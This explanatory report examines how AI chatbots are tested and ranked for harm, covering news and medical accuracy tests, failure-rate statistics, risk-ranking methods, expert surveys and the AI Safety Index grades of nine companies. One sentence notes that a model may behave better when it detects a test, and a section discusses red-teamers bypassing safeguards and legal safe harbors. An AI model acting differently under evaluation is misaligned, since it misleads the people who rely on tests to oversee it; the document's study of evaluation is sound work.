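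How a test defines failure can matter more than who grades it. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, 90% of the same answers failed.

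### Hearing the maker and publishing

Before publishing, a tester should send the maker the answers it plans to criticize and give it a few days to reply. The maker may point out that the tester misidentified the version or marked a correct answer wrong, but it should not be able to negotiate the grade.

Which? printed the replies it received. In 2026 Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample and said it had been unable to see the actual searches or responses. The first objection is fair. Which? could have prevented the second by sending Google the transcripts. Testers have some reason to hold questions back, because a company that has all of them can fix those answers without improving anything else. A tester can share the questions the product failed, along with its answers, and keep the rest for next year's test.

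Testers also disagree about whether to name products. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published its chatbot results only as totals. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that all the major chatbots it tested had repeated false claims, and that it did not want to single out a "worst offender". Totals are a reasonable way to describe a problem across the industry, but they don't help somebody choose a chatbot.

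Naming products is only fair if the differences between them are real. Perplexity came first in the 2025 Which? test with 71% and joint last in the 2026 test with 60%. These results could both be right, because the second test covered only money and the tools had changed, but chance probably contributed too. If a tool's scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 15 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Giving every tool the same questions reduces the noise in comparisons somewhat, but the 2026 gap between Gemini (68%) and Copilot (66%) is still too small to justify choosing one over the other. The specific errors that Which? found, such as the savings product that ChatGPT invented, are more useful than its league table.

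### ECRI's chatbot tests

ECRI tested chatbots that anyone can use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, because both patients and health care staff use them. It deliberately left out tools designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center. These included ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, which is for physicians only and draws on medical journals. A hospital therefore cannot use ECRI's findings to judge whether OpenEvidence is safe. The findings may be more relevant to the health sections that chatbot companies now promote because, as Digital Health Insights' *Misuse of AI chatbots tops 2026’s health tech risk list* (2026) pointed out, these run on the same models as the ordinary products.

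The best-documented failure concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. The current leaves the body through a return electrode, a large pad stuck to the skin. The pad has to lie flat over muscle with a good blood supply so that the current spreads out. Over a bony area the contact is poorer, and the current can concentrate in a small patch and heat the skin. ECRI asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to place the pad over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said yes, but a patient treated that way would have been at risk of burns.

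ECRI's experts also report that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor medical supplies and invented body parts. However, ECRI has not said publicly how many questions it asked, how often it repeated them or what share of the answers were dangerous. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* says only that testing "identified instances" of harmful recommendations, and the full report is restricted to members.

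This is probably enough for a warning. A nurse who learns that a chatbot got the electrode question wrong has good reason to check the manual instead. But a hospital deciding between a ban on chatbots and an hour of training would want to know whether the failure rate is one answer in ten or one in ten thousand. ECRI's public material does not include that rate. ECRI could fix much of this by publishing a one-page table of its questions, the dates and the results.

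### From one failure to a failure rate

One well-documented failure shows that a product can fail, but not how often. Google's complaint about the 15 questions therefore weakens the claim that ChatGPT is 58% accurate on money questions in general, but not the finding that ChatGPT invented a savings product.

To estimate a failure rate, a tester has to define a population of questions, draw a random sample from it and count the failures. Consumer groups can rarely draw that sample because only the companies hold the real conversations. Instead, they can use search trends or conversations donated by volunteers. Some groups do not try to count failures. In a trial of three AI tools for buying a car, Consumer Reports found that the tools frequently mixed up model years, which is useful for buyers to know even without a percentage.

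Chatbots can look good or bad depending on which questions a test includes. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently pushed, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. Forum AI's figures from three months earlier, on election questions, look terrible. The two tests covered different topics and counted failures differently, so neither result refutes the other.

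A larger test can at least check whether a small one was a fluke. After the BBC found errors in AI assistants' answers about the news, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries repeated the exercise in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and country they tested, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). (The EBU is the European association of public broadcasters.)

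### What a clean test can rule out

If a tester asks 300 health questions and finds no dangerous answers, the rule of three, the rule of thumb applied earlier to Anthropic's transcripts, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/300, or 1%. The test therefore cannot rule out a failure rate just below 1%.

According to OpenAI, 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and one percent of them is 400,000 people.

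| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | People a day, out of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 400,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 40 |

These figures are the upper limits consistent with the test result, and the true number could be zero. They count people who receive a dangerous answer, many of whom would ignore it or ask a doctor.

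As with Anthropic's transcripts, the bound holds only if the graders catch every dangerous answer, the trials are independent and the product stays the same afterwards. Thirty questions asked ten times each are not 300 independent trials, because a chatbot that answers a question safely once will probably do so again. The 300 questions must also be a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT about health. If the tester chose easy ones, the real rate could be far above 1%. The numbers of people affected are based on one question per person per day. If each person asked five, nearly 5% of people could get at least one bad answer that day.

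Even when a test finds failures, the failure rate remains very uncertain. If 3 of 300 answers are dangerous, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For ChatGPT's health users, that range corresponds to between 80,000 and more than a million people a day.

Outside testers can find common failures at little cost, but they cannot rule out rare ones. Showing that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous would require grading three million answers without finding a failure. A company could attempt this with its own logs and automated graders, but a consumer group with a panel of experts could not.

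### Humanity's First Exam

A high average score can also hide unreliable answers. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers set out to measure this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

The researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Given several chances, they solved every family of questions at least once, so they evidently had the ability. But when they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and across the versions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do at least once and what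 it did every time.

For the best models, simple probability accounts for much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to users, because someone who asks about the same medicine every week needs the chatbot to be right every week and can't tell from a single-try score how likely that is.

The scores are not everyday failure rates, though. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for models than everyday questions are. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and none of the questions needs the kind of expert knowledge the electrode question did.

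A hazard-ranking body could still borrow the design. It could ask the electrode question in four wordings, repeat each one several times, and report separately how often the chatbot answered correctly and how often it did so on every repeat. It could also copy the decision to publish only about 20% of the questions, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on the test.

### When the product changes during the test

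A thorough test takes long enough for an unannounced update to affect it. Common Sense Media's testing lasted four months. Its report is dated November 14, 2025, but the ChatGPT configuration it names dates from October 27. Either the testers did all their work on ChatGPT in less than three weeks, or some of the conversations were with an earlier configuration. Which? tested six tools in September 2025. It announced the results on November 18, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025). Some of the answers may have been out of date by then.

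A tester cannot prevent a company from updating its chatbot during testing, but can often detect an update. The tester can ask a few control questions 50 times each in the first week and again in the last. If the chatbot fails a question 10 times at the start and once at the end, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the tester should suspect that the company changed something. A few days before publication, the tester can also rerun the worst failures in both their original and new wordings. If only the original wording now gets a good answer, the company has probably corrected the response to that wording without fixing the underlying fault.

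Two of the five therapy apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores while Common Sense Media was testing them, leaving more than 3 million users without support. Common Sense Media reported that both had serious shortcomings but did not rate them because people could no longer download them. Publishing dated ratings anyway might have been better, in case the apps came back under another name.

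Repetition may also skew the results, because a hundred near-identical questions look like a test, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects one.

### Terms of use and a safe harbor for testers

AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing a product's safeguards, which is what adversarial testers try to do. A company that objects can close the tester's account or sue. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films, as he and the scientist Gary Marcus described in January 2024. The social network X sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech there, accusing it, among other things, of breaking the site's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case the following March, after CCDH had spent about eight months defending itself, and X appealed.

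In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows computer security norms, such as reporting a flaw to the company before making it public and not harming other users. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to close researchers' accounts for such work. A company could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or at least offer a fair appeal. More than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

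The obvious objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers. A company watching one account cannot easily tell a tester asking about explosives from somebody who wants to build a bomb, and a promise not to close the account would give the bomb-maker more time. Published attacks also help people who would never have found them alone. The proposal partly addresses these risks by withdrawing protection from anyone who uses an answer to do harm or publishes an attack without warning the company. Checking identities in advance would help with the rest, but it favors universities over journalists and small consumer groups, who do much of the testing of products on sale.

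Some testers have the opposite worry, that the promise is worth little if the company decides what counts as good faith. This seems the more serious problem for a hazard-ranking body, because a company is most tempted to allege bad faith when the research embarrasses it. An outside arbiter would be better, though companies have little reason to accept one voluntarily.

A company also cannot exempt testers from criminal law. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover a tester who poses as a child to get bad advice about eating disorders from an AI product.

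The safe harbor remains largely voluntary, and no US statute appears to require one. Several AI companies promise not to pursue people who follow their rules when reporting security flaws, but these promises do not always cover reports of harmful advice or bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, which a copyright exemption would not remove. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt.

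Which? can still ask about tax-free savings, and ECRI can still ask where to put an electrode, because ordinary questions do not bypass any safeguard. The legal risk falls mainly on people who test for deliberate misuse, and they may also lose their accounts halfway through a test.

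## How reports and tests become a ranked list

ECRI receives thousands of problem reports and runs its own tests, but its annual list includes only ten hazards, which its staff and advisers choose by judgment. Engineers in other industries often rate each danger on several scales and multiply the ratings instead. This method can put dangers in the wrong order when some are frequent and mild and others are rare and catastrophic, as is the case with AI, even though it looks more objective than judgment.

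### ECRI's procedure

Engineers, scientists, clinicians and other analysts at ECRI nominate topics for the list. They draw on problem reports sent to ECRI, incidents they have investigated, ECRI's laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research, and conversations with people such as nurses, purchasing staff and device suppliers. Specialists from ECRI's other programs and affiliates, together with outside advisers, review the nominations and select their top ten. ECRI then produces the final list from their choices, weighing six criteria.

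The table applies the criteria to two AI dangers. ECRI itself has assessed only the chatbots, and the last two columns are illustrations.

| Criterion | What ECRI considers | Chatbots giving wrong medical advice | An AI system helping someone start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How likely the hazard is to cause serious injury or death | Usually little harm, occasionally death | Could kill millions |
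| Frequency | How likely the hazard is, and whether it occurs often | Probably happens every day | Has never happened |
| Breadth | Whether many places will face it, or its effects will reach many people | Any hospital or home | The whole world |
| Insidiousness | How hard it is to recognize, and whether errors could multiply before anyone does | A wrong answer reads like a right one | Preparations may look like ordinary research |
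| Public profile | Whether it attracts publicity or the attention of regulators | High | High |
| Preventability | Whether practical steps taken now would prevent it or reduce the risk | Staff can check answers against a manual | Companies can block dangerous requests, though imperfectly |

Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree. Any one of the other five criteria can then justify including it. This rule is useful for frontier AI because a disaster that has never happened could be listed for its severity alone.

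Whether a hazard is preventable depends on who is reading the list. A hospital cannot retrain ChatGPT, but it can tell staff when not to rely on it. A hospital can do almost nothing to stop somebody from building a biological weapon, so that danger belongs on a list for AI companies and governments. ECRI also holds that an engineering fix that removes a hazard is always better than training people to avoid it. Such a fix already exists for the fifth hazard on the 2026 list. Patients have died because feeding tubes could be connected to intravenous lines, yet American hospitals have been slow to adopt connectors that fit only the right line. ECRI's public advice on chatbots is mostly that users should be careful, which is the weaker kind of remedy by its own standard.

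Public profile is the most doubtful criterion to copy, because publicity does not make a hazard more dangerous. Hospitals reasonably want to know what patients and regulators will ask them about. But AI companies and their critics are both good at generating publicity, so a body that ranks AI hazards should probably leave this criterion out.

Most of ECRI's sources of nominations, such as incident databases, product tests and research papers, have a counterpart in AI. Site visits are the exception. ECRI's staff can watch nurses work around a badly designed pump, but few outsiders can watch an AI company use its own models. An AI panel would therefore tend to nominate dangers that outsiders can see.

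ECRI calls the list "our judgment" about which risks need attention now. The list ranks kinds of danger and names products such as ChatGPT only as examples. Its position numbers are not measurements. The public brief explains the criteria but gives no scores or vote counts, so a reader cannot tell whether chatbots came first by a wide margin or by a single vote.

### The AI entries of 2025 and 2026

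AI ranked first in both 2025 and 2026, but the two entries describe different hazards. The top hazard for 2025 was "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies", according to ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*. It covered tools that hospitals use for imaging, diagnosis, documentation and scheduling. ECRI warned that these tools could give false results, work less well for some groups of patients and perpetuate biases in their data. The 2026 entry is narrower and concerns chatbots not designed for medicine.

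The two lists therefore do not show that the danger from AI stayed the same, or that hospitals have solved the problems of 2025. Dangerously low default alarm limits on anesthesia machines ranked sixth that year and are missing from the 2026 list, but ECRI warns that most hazards persist after they drop off. A hazard can lose its place because ECRI thinks another one needs attention more.

ECRI had apparently not published its 2027 list by December 5, 2026. Its latest announcement, dated December 3, was about its contract with the FDA (ECRI, 2026). The list has no fixed publication date. ECRI scheduled its public webcast on the 2025 list for early December 2024, whereas *Infographic* (Wicklund, 2026) presented the 2026 list in late January 2026.

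### Risk priority numbers

The best-known numerical alternative is the risk priority number. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product or process can fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect in time, and then multiply:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection.

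The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Difficulty of detection roughly matches ECRI's insidiousness criterion. The formula has no separate terms for breadth, public profile or preventability.

Suppose a team rates harmful medical advice from chatbots at 6 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 6 for detection. The score is 6 × 8 × 6 = 288. The team rates an AI-aided pandemic at 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 9 for detection. Its score is 10 × 1 × 9 = 90, so it ranks below medical advice.

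Now suppose the medical advice causes 1,000 deaths a year, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of an AI-aided pandemic that kills 10 million people. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so the pandemic's expected deaths are 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 a year. That is ten times as many as the medical advice causes, so the order reverses.

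The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. The table shows what happens if the yearly chance could lie anywhere between 0.001% and 1%.

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 1,000 from medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | One tenth |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Equal |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | Ten times |
| 1% | 100,000 | A hundred times |

The order is undetermined because the pandemic ranks higher only if its yearly chance is above one in 10,000. A body that needed a ranking could average over the range. If it treated each tenfold step as equally likely, the average chance would be about 0.14%, or roughly 14,500 expected deaths a year. But this average depends heavily on the top of the range. If the body thought the chance could not exceed 0.1%, the same calculation would give only about 2,150 expected deaths a year.

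Expected deaths also leave out some things that matter. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the pandemic would kill nobody in most centuries, while the medical advice would kill people every year. But society might never fully recover from a large enough catastrophe. The cost of prevention matters too. If a cheap warning could prevent half the deaths from medical advice, it might be the best use of the next million dollars even if the pandemic is the larger danger.

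### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal: they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, compares them to temperature, where 70 degrees is not twice as hot as 35. It criticizes guidance from Britain's aviation regulator for multiplying ratings as though one combination of likelihood and severity were exactly twice as risky as another.

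In the invented example, the medical advice has a severity rating of 6 and the pandemic has a 10, so the pandemic counts as less than twice as severe. But it would kill 10 million people, while a fatal piece of medical advice usually kills one. The labels are also arbitrary. If the team relabeled the top severity grade from 10 to 40, all ten grades would stay in the same order, but the pandemic would score 40 × 1 × 9 = 360 and overtake the medical advice. Because the ranking depends on the choice of labels, it gives the team little information about the hazards.

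Multiplying the ratings can also give very different hazards the same score. The 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings produce only 120 different products. A catastrophe that almost never occurs (10 × 1 × 6) scores 60, the same as a trivial fault that occurs fairly often (2 × 6 × 5).

*Expert Survey* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to rank areas of research on AI reliability and security, multiplying each area's average importance by its average tractability, both rated on a five-point scale. Monitoring of AI agents scores 19.70, based on nine raters' answers, and evaluation of cyber capabilities scores 19.13, based on four. If one of those four raters had given cyber evaluations one more point for importance, the score would have risen to 20.19 and the two areas would have changed places.

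A risk matrix is a simpler tool with similar problems. It is a table with grades of frequency along one side, grades of severity along the other and a priority, such as low, medium or high, in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same priority to risks of very different size, and two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Cox also concluded that nobody can divide a safety budget effectively on the basis of the categories alone. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. (Its authors are developing a quantitative tool of their own, so they have some interest in the matrix failing.)

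Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains it with a two-by-two matrix, in which a hazard is low risk if its likelihood and severity are both low, and medium risk if only one of them is high.

Suppose severity and frequency are each scored from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.3 then has a frequency of 0.45. The matrix rates it low, and its risk is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, although its risk is only 0.065. Every medium hazard here is a smaller risk than every low one, so choosing at random between a medium hazard and a low one would set better priorities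 than following the matrix.

Vatanpour and colleagues then checked how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The severe infections were indeed much rarer than the mild ones. The matrix put infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000 into the same low category. But the infections it rated medium were larger risks than those it rated low, and the researchers found a reversal only after they added invented data points that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

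A team can partly fix this by defining each grade as a factor of ten and adding the grades instead of multiplying them. Fatal medical advice kills one person at a time (grade 0, because 10<sup>0</sup> = 1) and does so 1,000 times a year (grade 3), for a total of 3. The pandemic kills 10 million people (grade 7) with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 (grade −3), for a total of 4. The totals are in the right order because adding exponents is the same as multiplying the numbers. But the team still has to estimate the chance of the pandemic, and the original occurrence rating of 1 only obscured how little anyone knows about that chance.

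### The case for rough rankings

Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, argues that risk matrices can still help. They get people in a workshop to discuss the risks properly, which Talbot thinks is sometimes worth more than the rating, and they direct decision-makers to the highest priorities. Talbot accepts most of what Cox and other critics found, but objects that they study the matrix apart from the information people put into it, much as a laboratory can establish a drug's lethal dose without learning how people use the drug.

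This defense is fair when hazards are familiar and differ greatly. A hospital can tell without an exact number that a pump that overdoses patients should rank above one with a cracked case, and a rough ranking is better than waiting for a precise one until after somebody has died. The defense is weaker for AI, because many of the common harms are mild and the gravest have never happened, and a matrix's rankings are most misleading for hazards with that pattern. People can also have the useful discussion without multiplying anything, as ECRI's reviewers presumably do.

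ECRI's rule that one criterion can suffice prevents the mistake in the invented example, because a low rating for frequency cannot cancel out a high one for severity. However, outsiders cannot recalculate a panel's judgment the way they can recalculate a risk priority number and dispute the 6 or the 8 that went into it. Two equally competent panels might choose different lists from the same evidence, and readers would have no way to find out why.

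### What AI experts rank highest

Asking more people is one way to depend less on a single panel. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants gave detailed ratings only for risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

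For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The averages gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and organizations carried on as usual. These five had the highest average severity:

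| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
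| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom of this table, so the order means very little. The average severity can also hide large differences in expected harm, because the levels are ordinal. An expert who is certain of level 3, which covers up to 99 deaths, has an average of 3. An expert who splits the points evenly between levels 1 and 5 also has an average of 3, but their expected death toll is at least half a million if the catastrophe takes the form of deaths. The estimated chance of catastrophe is more informative than the average.

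These chances are startlingly high, and there are good reasons to discount them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants specialize in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, that worried people may have been more likely to volunteer, and that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which required 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set their financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the harms already cost more than $10 billion each year. Even the higher threshold is easier to reach than a million deaths, so the chance of a million deaths is lower than the 21% chance of catastrophe.

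Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into one. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap: an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

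Saeri and colleagues also let all the experts choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whatever their specialty. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Power concentration followed with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by severity.

That category includes inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency, so it is probably the closest match to ECRI's top hazard. ECRI and the experts do not really contradict each other, because ECRI was advising hospitals about a single year, while the experts were considering harm to the whole world over five years. But chatbots' wrong medical answers would also fit the survey's category of false information, which is in the top five. The same hazard could rank fifth or 20th depending on which category someone puts it in. A ranking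 body should settle its categories before anyone votes, and check whether splitting or merging them changes the order.

The time horizon can matter just as much, so a reported rank is useless without the number of years it covers. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people about 33 global risks. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. For 2026 alone, they ranked eighth, with 4% of respondents naming them the top risk.

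### Separate lists, ranges and recorded dissent

A ranking body could publish one list of common harms and another of possible catastrophes. In the invented example, medical advice would head the first list and the pandemic would head the second, so the body could include both without guessing the pandemic's probability. It would need a dividing line between the lists, such as the one California's SB 53 draws for catastrophic risks. Some hazards, such as cyberattacks, would appear on both lists, because small attacks happen every day and a large one could cut off power to a whole country.

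Separate lists suit readers who can act on only one kind of danger, such as most hospitals. They do not help a government that has to divide one budget between the two kinds, because it still has to compare them. Separate lists also leave open what experts should assume about other people's efforts to reduce the dangers. In the survey, the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7% when experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures. The chance of one from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Anyone compiling a list of catastrophes should therefore state whether it assumes countermeasures.

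Ranges deal with uncertainty more directly. If the body thinks that medical advice causes between 300 and 3,000 deaths a year and that the pandemic accounts for 100 to 100,000 expected deaths, the ranges overlap and it should list the two as tied. It can add that, on its central estimate for medical advice, the pandemic would rank higher if the yearly chance of one is above one in 10,000. Researchers then know what they need to find out to settle the order. The survey's top five risks should likewise appear as an unranked group because their intervals all overlap. The overlap does not prove that the risks are equal, but it is a poor basis for ranking them.

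The body must also explain what a range covers. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities describes the uncertainty in the experts' average, not the spread of their opinions. Because about 120 people rated this risk, an interval this wide implies that their individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Some experts must therefore have put the chance of catastrophe above 45%, and many others far below the average. Recruiting more experts would shrink the interval even if they disagreed just as much. A chart of the individual answers would mislead readers less, and anyone can draw one because Saeri and colleagues have published their data.

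Recording dissent and the reasons for it can help readers interpret a rating. Experts in the survey rated the welfare of AI systems low, but their comments showed that the scale had no place for harm to an AI system and that several of them did not know how to answer. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a verdict on its importance. Without the comments, readers would probably have mistaken the ratings for a judgment that the risk hardly matters.

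Comments also help show whether participants disagree about facts or values. On the risk that AI pursues its own goals, one participant doubted that AI tools could form goals yet, except perhaps some that companies were testing privately, while another thought substantial harm was likely even with countermeasures. Better evidence could bring these two closer together. Other disagreements are mostly about values, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do, and evidence will not settle those. Saeri and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement.

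Publishing dissenting opinions has drawbacks. A company that dislikes a warning can quote the one panelist who voted against it, and a busy hospital manager will not read the dissents. A ranking body could limit these problems by printing a short dissent only when, say, at least a quarter of the panel would have left the hazard off the list. A simpler option for ECRI would be to print, beside each hazard, how many reviewers had it in their own top ten.

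## How AI companies are graded on what they publish

A regulator can use a ranked list of hazards to see which dangers matter most, but not which companies are taking precautions against them. Safety indexes grade the companies themselves, based mostly on what those companies publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on the American school scale, from A+ to F. The institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. In the fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, no company got an overall grade above C+.

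### From 37 indicators to one grade

The institute's staff first choose indicators, which are practices or results they can look up for every company. The current 37 fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and whether outsiders run or review any of them.
- Current Harms (nine) covers models' scores on public safety tests, users' privacy, serious incidents and military work.
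- Safety Frameworks (four) covers a company's written policy on which severe dangers it watches for and what it will do about them.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

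The staff choose companies mainly by how capable their models are, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. For the July edition, they gathered evidence until June 3 from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results. They also emailed each company 35 questions about things outsiders can rarely look up, such as its financial ties to the evaluators it hires. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

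Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, volunteered as reviewers. Each graded the domains in their own field and decided how much each indicator within a domain should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the domains:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6.

An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. The institute evidently rounds down when it turns scores back into letters, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

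Counting the domains equally is also a choice, and it gives the four indicators for Existential Safety the same combined influence as the ten for Information Sharing. Those ten include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could disagree with that call, so the endorsement indicator measures opinion as much as conduct.

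### The grades of July 2026

The last column gives scores from a year earlier, in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.64 |
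| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.06 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | not graded |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.37 |
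| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | not graded |

Six of the seven companies graded in both summers improved, while the seventh, xAI, fell sharply. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. They also found no data on whether xAI's models can do AI research.

Smaller changes mean little. The Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July, just below the boundary at 2.3. (One passage in the July report still calls the new score a C+.) Between the two reports, the institute also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, so a company's score could have changed even if its practices had not. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is almost certainly smaller than the reviewers' ordinary disagreements, but readers cannot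 check this because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

Mistral came last on its debut and told AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. It may have a point about some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model. That is very hard once anyone can download the model, as they can with many of Mistral's. But a company that releases downloadable models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral has not.

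### Swapping two companies by changing the weights

A reader who cares mainly about future catastrophes might give more weight to a company's safety framework and less to its current harms. This reweighting favors xAI, which has published a framework, over Z.ai, which has not. The table recalculates both companies' overall scores from their letter grades, keeping the other four domains at a weight of 1.

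| Weight of Current Harms | Weight of Safety Frameworks | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
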